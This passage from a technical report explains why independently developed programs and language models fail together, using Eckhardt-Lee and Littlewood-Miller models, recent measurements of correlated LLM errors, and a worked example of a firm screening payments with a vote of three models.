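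Knight and Leveson's best evidence is that another group, led by NASA, also rejected independence in an experiment with 20 programs from four universities. That group included Kelly and used development methods close to those at UCLA. The critics still had a point about process. According to *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026), later work by Cai, Lyu and Vouk showed that better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures can greatly reduce coincident failures. Overlap therefore depends on how people develop the programs, so the 1986 numbers are not a reliable estimate for another project.

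### Several ordinary versions or one good one

Voting helped a great deal in the Knight and Leveson experiment, even though the programs did not fail independently. Averaged over every possible group of three programs, a two-out-of-three vote failed on about 37 cases per million, 19 times fewer than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about one case per million, roughly 640 times fewer than the average single program.

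In 1997 Les Hatton argued that a gain like the first one was large enough to justify the expense. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) summarise his case in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*. A developer who could afford three ordinary programs could instead spend the money on one excellent program. If voting reduces failures 19-fold, that program must be 19 times as reliable as an ordinary one to match the vote, and Hatton did not think state-of-the-art development achieved that. He expected the advantage of voting to grow as the individual programs got better.

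Littlewood and colleagues checked this last claim against two sets of data. In the Knight and Leveson data, they imitated a better development process by removing the worst programs one at a time. The gain from voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92-fold after 15. On the whole, this supports Hatton. The data from the NASA experiment suggest the opposite. Its researchers had run the programs under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Voting reduced failures only about twofold when the average program failed 38 times per million, but 64-fold when it failed about 6,400 times per million.

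Littlewood and colleagues accepted that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. In their own preliminary models, the dependence between programs could rise or fall as reliability improved. They concluded that a developer cannot assume diversity is always the better choice, and has to measure how strongly the failures depend on one another.

Another argument for diversity does not need an exact estimate of the gain. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe diversity as insurance against a development project that happens to turn out badly. The worst of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs accounted for about half of all the failures. A developer who commissioned only one program might have got that one, but in a group of three, two better programs would usually have outvoted it. However, the 19-fold gain is an average, and some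 groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A developer who can identify the best program in advance may therefore do better by using it alone.

### Why separately written programs fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programs can fail together even if the programmers who wrote them had no contact. Of all the programs that programmers might write from a specification, a proportion θ(x) would fail on a particular input x. Littlewood and colleagues call θ(x) the difficulty of the input. An input that every programmer handles correctly has a difficulty of 0, and one that half of them get wrong has a difficulty of 0.5.

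If we pick two programs independently at random and run both on x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². In use, the inputs vary too. If E is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, then one program fails with probability E[θ] and both fail with probability E[θ²].

The variance of θ is its average squared distance from its mean. Multiplying out the square gives Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])², and rearranging gives the main result:

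probability that both fail = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts. The variance is never negative, so on average two programs fail together at least that often. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult, which is very unlikely for real software. Even programs that rarely fail may not fail independently, because independence depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs.

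Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time, so independence would give two tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails is evidence that the second condition holds, which makes tails more likely for the other coin. Similarly, one program's failure is evidence that the input is difficult, which raises the probability that the second program fails from E[θ] to E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

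The effect can be large. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure and the rest have difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but in the example they do so on 0.37%. When the first program fails on an input, the second has a 64% chance of failing on it too.

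For a two-out-of-three vote, the earlier formula 3p² − 2p³ still holds for each input if θ(x) replaces p, and the system's failure rate is the average over all inputs, E[3θ² − 2θ³]. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and no input makes more than 10% of programs fail. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion then takes 17 programs, whereas the independence formula predicts that five are enough.

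When an input makes more than half of the programs fail, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong result more likely. As the number of programs grows, the system's failure rate approaches the proportion of such inputs rather than zero. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the system is most reliable with seven programs, and adding more makes it less reliable.

The model has two practical limits. It gives averages over all the programs that people might write, but two particular programs may fail on completely different inputs. Estimating θ(x) also takes many programs for the same specification, which was far too expensive when people had to write them all.

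### The payment vote with correlated errors

The three payment models can take the place of the programs in the Eckhardt and Lee model. Suppose that 1% of bad payments are skilful forgeries that fool each model with probability 0.505, and that the other 99% fool each model with probability 0.005. Each model still wrongly approves 1% of bad payments overall:

0.01 × 0.505 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.01

For the two-out-of-three vote, the formula 3θ² − 2θ³ gives 0.5075 for the skilful forgeries and about 0.000075 for the rest:

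0.01 × 0.5075 + 0.99 × 0.000075 ≈ 0.0051

The vote therefore wrongly approves about 0.51% of bad payments, 17 times the 0.03% expected if the models failed independently. Adding a second and third model only halves the error rate.

Out of 100,000 bad payments, 1,000 are skilful forgeries. A single model approves about 505 of these and 495 of the others. Voting reduces the 495 to about 7 but raises the 505 to 507, because each model is slightly more likely than not to approve a skilful forgery. A vote of five models would still approve about 0.51% of bad payments. With a huge number of models, the rate would return to 1%, because a majority would approve almost every skilful forgery.

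Requiring all three models to approve lowers the rate further. The chance that all three approve is θ³, so the rate is 0.01 × 0.505³ + 0.99 × 0.005³, or about 0.13%. That is a quarter of the majority rule's rate, but if the models failed independently, it would be 0.0001%.

These results depend on how the mistakes cluster, which a single model's error rate does not reveal. In every row of this table, each model wrongly approves 1% of bad payments:

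| How the difficulty varies | Two out of three approve | All three approve |
|---|---|---|
| All bad payments are equally difficult | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| 5% fool each model with probability 0.105, the rest with 0.005 | 0.16% | 0.006% |
| 1% fool each model with probability 0.505, the rest with 0.005 | 0.51% | 0.13% |
| 0.5% fool every model every time, the rest fool each with probability of about 0.005 | 0.51% | 0.50% |
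| 1% fool every model every time, the rest fool none | 1% | 1% |

The third and fourth rows have the same majority error rate, but a veto helps a great deal in the third because at least one model often catches a skilful forgery. It hardly helps in the fourth, where all three models miss every skilful forgery. The firm therefore has to know how often all three models are wrong together, as well as how often two are, to choose between a majority and a veto.

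With independent errors, the veto stops 0.03 more bad payments out of 100 than the majority rule does, so its $29,000 of extra checks is worthwhile only if a typical bad payment costs nearly $1 million. With the errors in the third row, it stops about 0.39 more. If wrong blocks of good payments remain independent, the veto is then worthwhile once a typical bad payment costs about $75,000.

### Methods with different weaknesses

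Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from one population, so an input that is difficult for one program is, on average, just as difficult for the others. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, for example with different programming languages or testing regimes. An input then has one difficulty for method A, θ_A(x), and another for method B, θ_B(x). A program from each method fails on x with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and averaging over the inputs gives:

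probability that both fail = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, which a variance cannot be, and two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

For the payments, suppose that half of the bad ones are forged invoices and half are genuine invoices with a thief's account number. One checker is a language model that reads the invoice. It misses 0.2% of the forgeries and 1.8% of the changed account numbers. A second checker, which compares account numbers with the supplier's payment history, misses 1.8% of the forgeries and 0.2% of the changed numbers. Each misses 1% overall. The probability that both miss a forgery is 0.002 × 0.018 = 0.000036, and it is the same for a changed account number, so together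 they miss 0.0036% of bad payments. If their misses were independent across all bad payments, they would miss 0.01%. Two language models that both had the first checker's miss rates would miss 0.016%.

In forced diversity, engineers deliberately make the methods differ. Littlewood and colleagues cite the flight-control software of the Airbus A320 as an example. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. Forced diversity can therefore make one type of shared mistake less likely and another type more likely. It also brings no benefit if the methods differ only in ways unrelated to what makes an input difficult.

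### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it cheap to produce many programs from one specification, which removes the main financial objection to N-version programming. The technical objection, that versions tend to fail together, may remain. In the mailing-list discussion *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Thomas (2026) recalled Knight and Leveson's explanation that people who learned in much the same way make the same kinds of mistakes, and suggested that language models might have a similar weakness. Three studies from 2026 measured the overlap in failures.

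*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with their original specification. The researchers combined five coding agents (AI systems that can write, run and correct programs) with various language models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. When the researchers ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs, 27 never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail on the same input about 115 times, but this happened 429 times.

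Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the same two of the 15 conditions, both of which involve the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Using different programming languages did not reliably prevent shared failures. Among 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

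Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for three. But one very bad program caused more than half of the individual failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173, so a large part of the improvement came from outvoting that program.

The remaining failures illustrate the Eckhardt and Lee model well. The published counts are what one would expect if 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs. The difficulty θ of those inputs would then be 18/48, or 0.375, and the formula 3θ² − 2θ³ gives a 31.6% chance that a vote of three fails on each. This predicts about 133 failures per million, close to the observed 131. On those inputs, voting lowers the chance of failure only from 37.5% to 31.6%.

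This experiment used a single specification, published in 1986, so the models' training data may have included discussions of it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. On average, 88% of single programs passed every test for their problem, compared with 90% of three-program votes and 91% of five-program votes.

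Using different models mattered most. Groups of three programs from more than one model achieved 44% of the gain that independence would have given, compared with 27% for three programs from the same model. Using more than one language raised the figure from 37% to 44%, and varying the prompt made little difference. Programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as those of the maximum allowed size, where a safety system most needs the extra protection.

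The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They considered only overall quantities such as the grid's size, although the task depended on how values were arranged on the grid. A firm that tested its payment models on a few dozen forgeries could likewise overestimate their diversity, because models with the same weakness may happen to fail on different forgeries.

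The results also bear on Hatton's question of whether to buy several versions or one good one. No combination of models beat the best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which was correct 98% of the time. The best combination, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, was correct 97% of the time. Weaker models can outvote a strong one when it is right. The researchers did not test the largest models of the time, so the exact figures will not carry over to current models, but the comparison is easy to repeat. Before paying for three models, the firm should check whether their vote beats its best model alone.

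Almeida and colleagues applied the Eckhardt-Lee and Littlewood-Miller models directly. They took three contest problems for which people had submitted thousands of programs before language models were in common use, and had 14 language models write thousands more. They then formed pairs that fail only if both programs fail, and divided the average failure rate of a single program by that of a pair. If programs failed independently, each with probability p, this ratio would be 1/p, or 100,000 for programs that fail once in 100,000 inputs.

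Pairs of AI-written programs and pairs of human-written programs both fell well short of this. On one problem, at a failure rate of one in 100,000, the ratio was 119 for two AI-written programs, 212 for two human-written programs and 407 for one of each. On another problem, some mixed pairs did better than they would have if their failures had been independent, so the covariance was negative, which Littlewood and Miller had said was possible. One reason is that people and AI systems found different inputs difficult. On that problem, about three-quarters of the test inputs caused 43% of the human-written programs to fail, but only about 2.5% of those written by commercial AI models.

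The largest ratios in this study deserve little trust. To reach very low failure rates, Almeida and colleagues discarded the less reliable programs until most of those left were perfect, so a few remaining faults could determine the result. One combination of human-written programs and programs from smaller AI models had a ratio above 2.9 million. Almeida and colleagues call that figure deceptive because the pair's reliability came almost entirely from the human-written program.

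The same problem may explain why the studies' findings on programming languages differ. Almeida and colleagues found that combining languages often greatly improved reliability, while the other two studies found little or no reliable benefit. The study of 224 problems is probably the better guide, since Almeida and colleagues had only three problems and their biggest gains came from the filtered groups.

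Some tools use AI-written variants for a narrower purpose. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to rewrite an existing program in different but equivalent forms. This can protect against a bug in the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, because the bug may not affect every variant. Mistakes in the original program remain, because equivalent variants share them.

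The finding about mixed pairs is probably the most useful one for the payment firm. Almeida and colleagues found that increasing the randomness of the models' output made AI-written programs fail together less often, but had no such effect on pairs that already contained a human-written program. A fourth language model, or more random sampling from the first three, may therefore add less than a check that works differently, such as having a clerk telephone the supplier. The clerk will make mistakes too, but the supplier will not confirm a payment it never requested, even if the forged invoice looks perfect to all three models.

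## Measuring whether AI models make the same mistakes

The estimate that a majority vote lets through 0.51% of bad payments depends on an invented pattern of difficulty. To get a real figure, the payment firm has to measure how often its own models err on the same payments. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often errors overlap across large numbers of language models. They find far more overlap than independent errors would produce, but they disagree about its cause and about how much choosing models carefully can reduce it.

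### The procedure

The firm starts with past payments whose correct verdicts it knows, and has every candidate model judge all of them. The correct verdicts should come from records such as confirmed frauds, not from another language model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models acting as graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right when it makes the same mistake. Even a simple grading program needs checking. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, at first used one that misread long answers, which made one model's measured accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points.

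The firm then builds a table with a row for each bad payment and a column for each model, and enters 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Good payments go in a separate table.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of two models, and p₁₂ the share of bad payments on which both are wrong. The correlation between their errors is:

ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation between two models' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models err on exactly the same payments. In the example with skilful forgeries, each model errs on 1% of bad payments and any two both err on about 0.26%, so ρ is about 0.25.

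The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the actual ones. For k models whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, it is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where polling ten members of one family yields less information than polling ten strangers. If a single vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n, and the average of k votes with pairwise correlation ρ has variance v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. Setting these two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula. Three payment models with a correlation of 0.25 amount to two effective votes. Adding more models with the same correlation can never raise the number above 1/ρ, which is four here.

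The co-failure rate, β, is the share of rows in which every model is wrong. In the example, β is 0.13%, which is also the rate at which bad payments get through when a single veto is enough to block them.

Each figure needs a confidence interval, because shared mistakes are rare. The Clopper–Pearson interval suits β because it uses exact binomial probabilities and so works even when the count is zero. If none of 1,000 known bad payments gets past all three models, the 95% interval for β runs from 0 to 0.37%, so the firm could not rule out the 0.13% in the example.

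The firm can use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the correlation and the effective number of votes. It draws 1,000 rows from the table at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes both figures. After doing this 10,000 times, it takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the results for each figure. At a 1% error rate, 1,000 bad payments would yield only about ten mistakes per model, of which a given pair of models would share two or three, so the range would be wide. A more efficient test includes a larger share of skilful forgeries than the firm normally sees, then weights the results by how common each kind of payment is.

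The firm should also recheck every payment that all the models appeared to get wrong. If its own record of a payment is wrong, accurate models will all appear to fail on it, which inflates both ρ and β.

Finally, the firm can check whether the models still err together on equally difficult payments. The simplest way is to group the payments by difficulty and compute the correlation within each group. In the example, the correlation is 0.25 overall, but zero among the skilful forgeries and zero among the other bad payments.

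### How much the models' mistakes overlap

Kim and colleagues used three datasets. The first contains answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, taken from a leaderboard run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The second contains answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, taken from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. The third contains 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

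When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on HELM, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. On HELM, this agreement was about 13.5 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 2.2 points higher when they shared a developer. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 points, a shared base architecture added 7.6, and higher accuracy added about 5.

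The random baseline is probably too low, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to pick the same ones. The measure also doesn't work for the payments, where two wrong verdicts always match, so the firm has to count how often both models are wrong.

Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen language model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared errors cannot explain the whole difference.

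Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy more directly. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, simply because they are good. The measure that Goel and colleagues devised, called CAPA, removes this chance agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

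Observed agreement uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so two models that only slightly prefer different options still count as fairly similar. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two equally accurate models that give plain yes-or-no verdicts, CAPA equals the correlation ρ.

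Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. If this pattern holds for payments, a firm that upgrades all three models will lower their individual error rates but may lose part of the benefit of voting.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what the overlap does to a vote. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a verdict as right if it matched their most common answer. Other tests asked the models to pick the more plausible of two explanations, or the better of two chatbot replies. Each test had 1,000 items:

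| Task | Majority vote of nine | Best single model | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% right | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |
| Chatbot replies (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 1.99 |

On MNLI, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, and the 95% interval for the effective number of votes was 2.07 to 2.31. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A panel of five had 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four models added only 0.22. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number of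 votes to 1.94.

Kohli chose the best single model in hindsight, which slightly overstates its accuracy, though probably by less than the 6.5 points that separate it from the panel on SNLI. A larger problem is that many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous. On those, the most common human answer may be just an opinion, so a model that disagrees with it has not clearly made a mistake. But the chatbot test has more definite answers, and it produced the lowest effective number of all. Newer models have since replaced several members of the panel, such as GPT-4o, so these figures are no substitute for the firm's own measurement.

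### Why the co-failure rate limits any vote

Chen showed that β sets a ceiling on what combining models can achieve. Consider any system whose output is always one of its members' answers, such as a vote, or a router that sends each question to one model. On a question that every member gets wrong, the system has only wrong answers to choose from. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 − β. If the best single model has accuracy a, the most that any such system can gain over it is:

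(1 − β) − a

This limit is easy to compute before anyone builds the system. Chen measured it for up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

| Task | Models | Questions all models got wrong | β (95% interval) | Best single model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
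| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (up to 3%) | 84.6% | 100% |

The ceiling is the gain from choosing perfectly among the answers, and real systems may gain much less. Chen tried four routers on an easier mix of questions, and the best captured only 9% of the possible gain, with an interval that included zero.

The zero for science is also misleading, because when 52 models answer a multiple-choice question, at least one will often guess right. Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked the models to write their own answers, which a panel of five language models graded. There were ten questions (12.7%) that every model got wrong.

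Payment checks are even more open to this problem because they have only two possible verdicts. A useless model that blocks half of all payments at random would halve β for bad payments, but it would also block half of the honest ones. The firm should therefore always read β together with the false alarm rate.

A system can exceed the ceiling if something other than its members can determine the output, such as the rule about verified accounts or the clerk's call to the supplier.

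Many evaluations report only the average pairwise correlation, but Chen points out that it cannot reveal β when there are three or more models. These two invented cases show why. Each covers 100,000 bad payments:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model approves | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Each pair of models both approve | 250 | 250 |
| All three approve | 250 | 0 |
| Majority vote approves | 250 | 750 |
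| Single veto approves | 250 | 0 |

In case A, the 250 bad payments that both models in a pair miss are the same for all three pairs. In case B, they are different for each pair. In both cases, the correlation is 0.24 and the effective number of votes is 2.02. But the veto stops every bad payment in case B and is no better than the majority vote in case A. A firm that knew only the correlation could not tell which rule to use.

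Estimating β from pairwise correlations requires an assumption about how larger groups of models fail together. One common assumption is that each model has a hidden score on each question, which follows a bell curve and partly depends on a factor that all the models share. The model fails if its score falls below a threshold. On the mathematics questions, this approach predicted a β of 2.1%, but the actual rate was 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Fitting a separate correlation for every pair of models raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The gap was absent for pairs and grew as Chen added models.

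Chen's explanation is that all the models get the same small share of questions wrong, whatever their overall correlation. If so, adding models lowers β towards that share but never below it.

The correlation between the hidden scores is easy to confuse with the lower correlation between the 0s and 1s in the error table. An earlier version of Chen's analysis confused the two and predicted a β of 0.16%, which made the actual rate look 32 times too high. Counting the rows in which every model is wrong avoids this problem.

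### The dispute over difficult questions

Models might get the same questions wrong because they share a flaw, such as gaps in similar training data, or because some questions are hard for all of them. Kohli and Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, reached opposite conclusions about how much of this overlap comes from question difficulty.

Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 human annotators disagreed and sorted the items into three groups. If the nine models had erred independently within each group, the MNLI panel would have been about 94% accurate instead of 72%. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of this shortfall to shared difficulty, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three. Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which preserved the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between the models. The average correlation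 fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

Zinner estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, using records of 395 models on 27,842 questions. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. In a common form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is:

σ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The analyst fits these values to all the answers, then checks whether two models still err together more often than the fitted values predict. The median CAPA between models was 0.498, but the median correlation remaining after this adjustment was −0.018. Only 4.18% of the possible model pairs had enough questions in common to compare. Zinner therefore gave 1,500 new questions to a fixed set of ten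 models and found a small remaining dependence of 0.068.

The two studies define difficulty differently. Suppose an experienced clerk would spot a forgery at once, but every language model misses it. The forgery is easy by Kohli's measure, so the shared failure counts as evidence that the models are alike. By Zinner's measure it is hard because the models fail on it, so difficulty fully explains the shared failure, which then gives no evidence that the models are alike.

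*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tested how much this choice matters. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the kind of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used, and found that allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations and made some slightly negative. This seems to support Zinner. But when they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, the correlations among those models almost vanished, then reappeared as they added models from other developers. If all the models in a study have the same blind spot, the method cannot distinguish it from difficulty. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough account of hidden factors can explain any pattern of shared errors.

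Zinner's figure is therefore probably an upper estimate of how much difficulty explains, and weak evidence that the models share no flaws. Kohli's is probably a lower estimate, because human disagreement mostly reflects ambiguity and so misses questions that are clear but hard, and because the explained share rose when Kohli used finer groups. Goel and colleagues also concluded that difficulty was not a major reason for the trend they found, since similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

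The unadjusted figures, rather than those adjusted for difficulty, predict the failures of a system that has to answer hard questions. Variation in difficulty is enough to cause these failures, as in the Eckhardt and Lee model. The correlation between the firm's models is zero after adjusting for difficulty, but their majority vote still approves about half of the skilful forgeries.

The adjusted figures help in choosing a remedy. If two models share errors that other models avoid, replacing one of the two should help. If a forgery fools every available model, adding another will not help much, and the firm needs a different kind of check. If the system is allowed to decline cases, it can also decline the hard ones, provided that it can recognise them in advance.

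Ordinary test questions can also miss causes of shared failure that appear only in unusual conditions. When one of Zinner's stress tests gave models severely conflicting instructions, they failed together 4.3 times as often. The payment firm should therefore include invoices that contain misleading instructions in its test set.

### Choosing members that fail differently

Taking models from different companies is the obvious way to get diversity, and the one that deVadoss and Artzt recommend. It does reduce correlation, but usually not by much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found the largest difference:

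| Study | Correlation within a model family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | about 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, easier mix of questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false statements | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel, the two models came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Zinner grouped models by which questions they failed and found that the groups had almost no relation to vendors. However, Jo and colleagues found two clusters among the Hugging Face models that seemed to match the models' developers, so a model's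 origin may still matter in some collections.

Choosing models that differ in size or design does not reliably prevent shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models of similar size shared more errors, but the errors of large, accurate models overlapped strongly even when their developers and architectures differed. Goel and colleagues suspected that an unconventional architecture would not be enough to make a model's errors different. They also found that the similarity between models' errors rose more steeply with accuracy among models given extra training to follow instructions, the kind a firm would normally buy.

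Lower correlation does not necessarily mean many fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same statements and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. Rearranging the definition of ρ splits this rate into two parts:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models' errors were independent, they would overlap at a rate of p₁p₂; the rest of the overlap comes from correlation. To compare model families, Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged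 from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether both models came from the same family.

These models were wrong on roughly one false statement in five, and at that rate independent errors alone produce about half of the overlap. The payment models are wrong on only one bad payment in 100. With a correlation of 0.25, two models would both be wrong on 0.26% of bad payments, and independent errors would account for only 0.01 percentage points of that. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would then reduce the share of bad payments that both models approve by about a quarter, from 0.37% to 0.27%. Diversity would therefore help the payment firm more than the results of Gorbett and colleagues suggest, if the firm can find models with less correlated errors.

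A test of whether models make the same mistakes should compare only models of similar accuracy. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models of mixed quality. On the harder questions, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because the weaker models outvoted it. When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points.

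In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose diverse ensemble members without graded answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shorten two models' responses together. The program exploits repeated patterns, so responses with similar structure compress better together than apart. They removed the effects of length and character frequency by comparing the responses with shuffled versions of themselves.

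Pairs of models that scored as more different on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks. The association was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22. To estimate its uncertainty on each benchmark, Tieman and Markou resampled whole models instead of pairs, because every model belongs to 37 pairs and one unusual model would affect all of them.

They then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models, took the 200 most diverse, and compared them with groups of similar accuracy. The results per 100 questions depend on how many members must agree before the group gives an answer (comparison groups in brackets):

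| Rule | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer wins | 78.1 (76.8) | 14.6 (15.7) | 7.3 (7.5) |
| Three of five agree | 72.4 (71.6) | 11.4 (12.7) | 16.1 (15.7) |
| Four of five agree | 50.7 (51.8) | 5.0 (5.7) | 44.3 (42.5) |
| All five agree | 28.0 (28.2) | 1.4 (1.9) | 70.6 (70.0) |

Under a majority rule, choosing diverse members eliminated about a tenth of the wrong answers and left the number of unanswered questions about the same. Under the four-of-five rule, the diverse groups gave slightly fewer wrong answers, mainly because they answered fewer questions. When Tieman and Markou compared groups that answered the same number of questions, the advantage almost disappeared.

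The drawback was clearest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Even under the majority rule, the diverse groups left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and gave 1.2 fewer correct answers, though they also gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers.

The best member of each diverse group, which Tieman and Markou picked using separate questions, still got more questions right than the majority vote, at 84.7 out of 100 compared with 72.4. The best member gave at most 15.3 wrong answers. The vote gave at most 3.9 fewer but left 16.1 questions unanswered, or at least four for each wrong answer avoided. That trade would suit the payment firm, because a clerk can check a held payment for $5 and a paid forgery may cost thousands, but not a system that has to answer every question.

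When there are few candidate models, the firm can test every combination instead of relying on indirect measures of diversity. Eight models form only 56 groups of three. The firm can use half of its graded payments to compute each group's error rates under a majority rule and under a veto, then retest the best group on the other half. The retest is needed because the group that scores best out of 56 will usually have been partly lucky. The firm should also compare these groups with the best single model.

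Thieves change their methods, so the firm also needs a way to detect shared mistakes after deployment, when it does not yet know which payments are bad. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking models about pairs of statements of which exactly one is true. For example, the firm could ask each model, in separate questions, whether an account belongs to the supplier and whether it belongs to someone else. If two models answer yes to both questions, both are wrong about the same question, even if nobody knows whose account it is.

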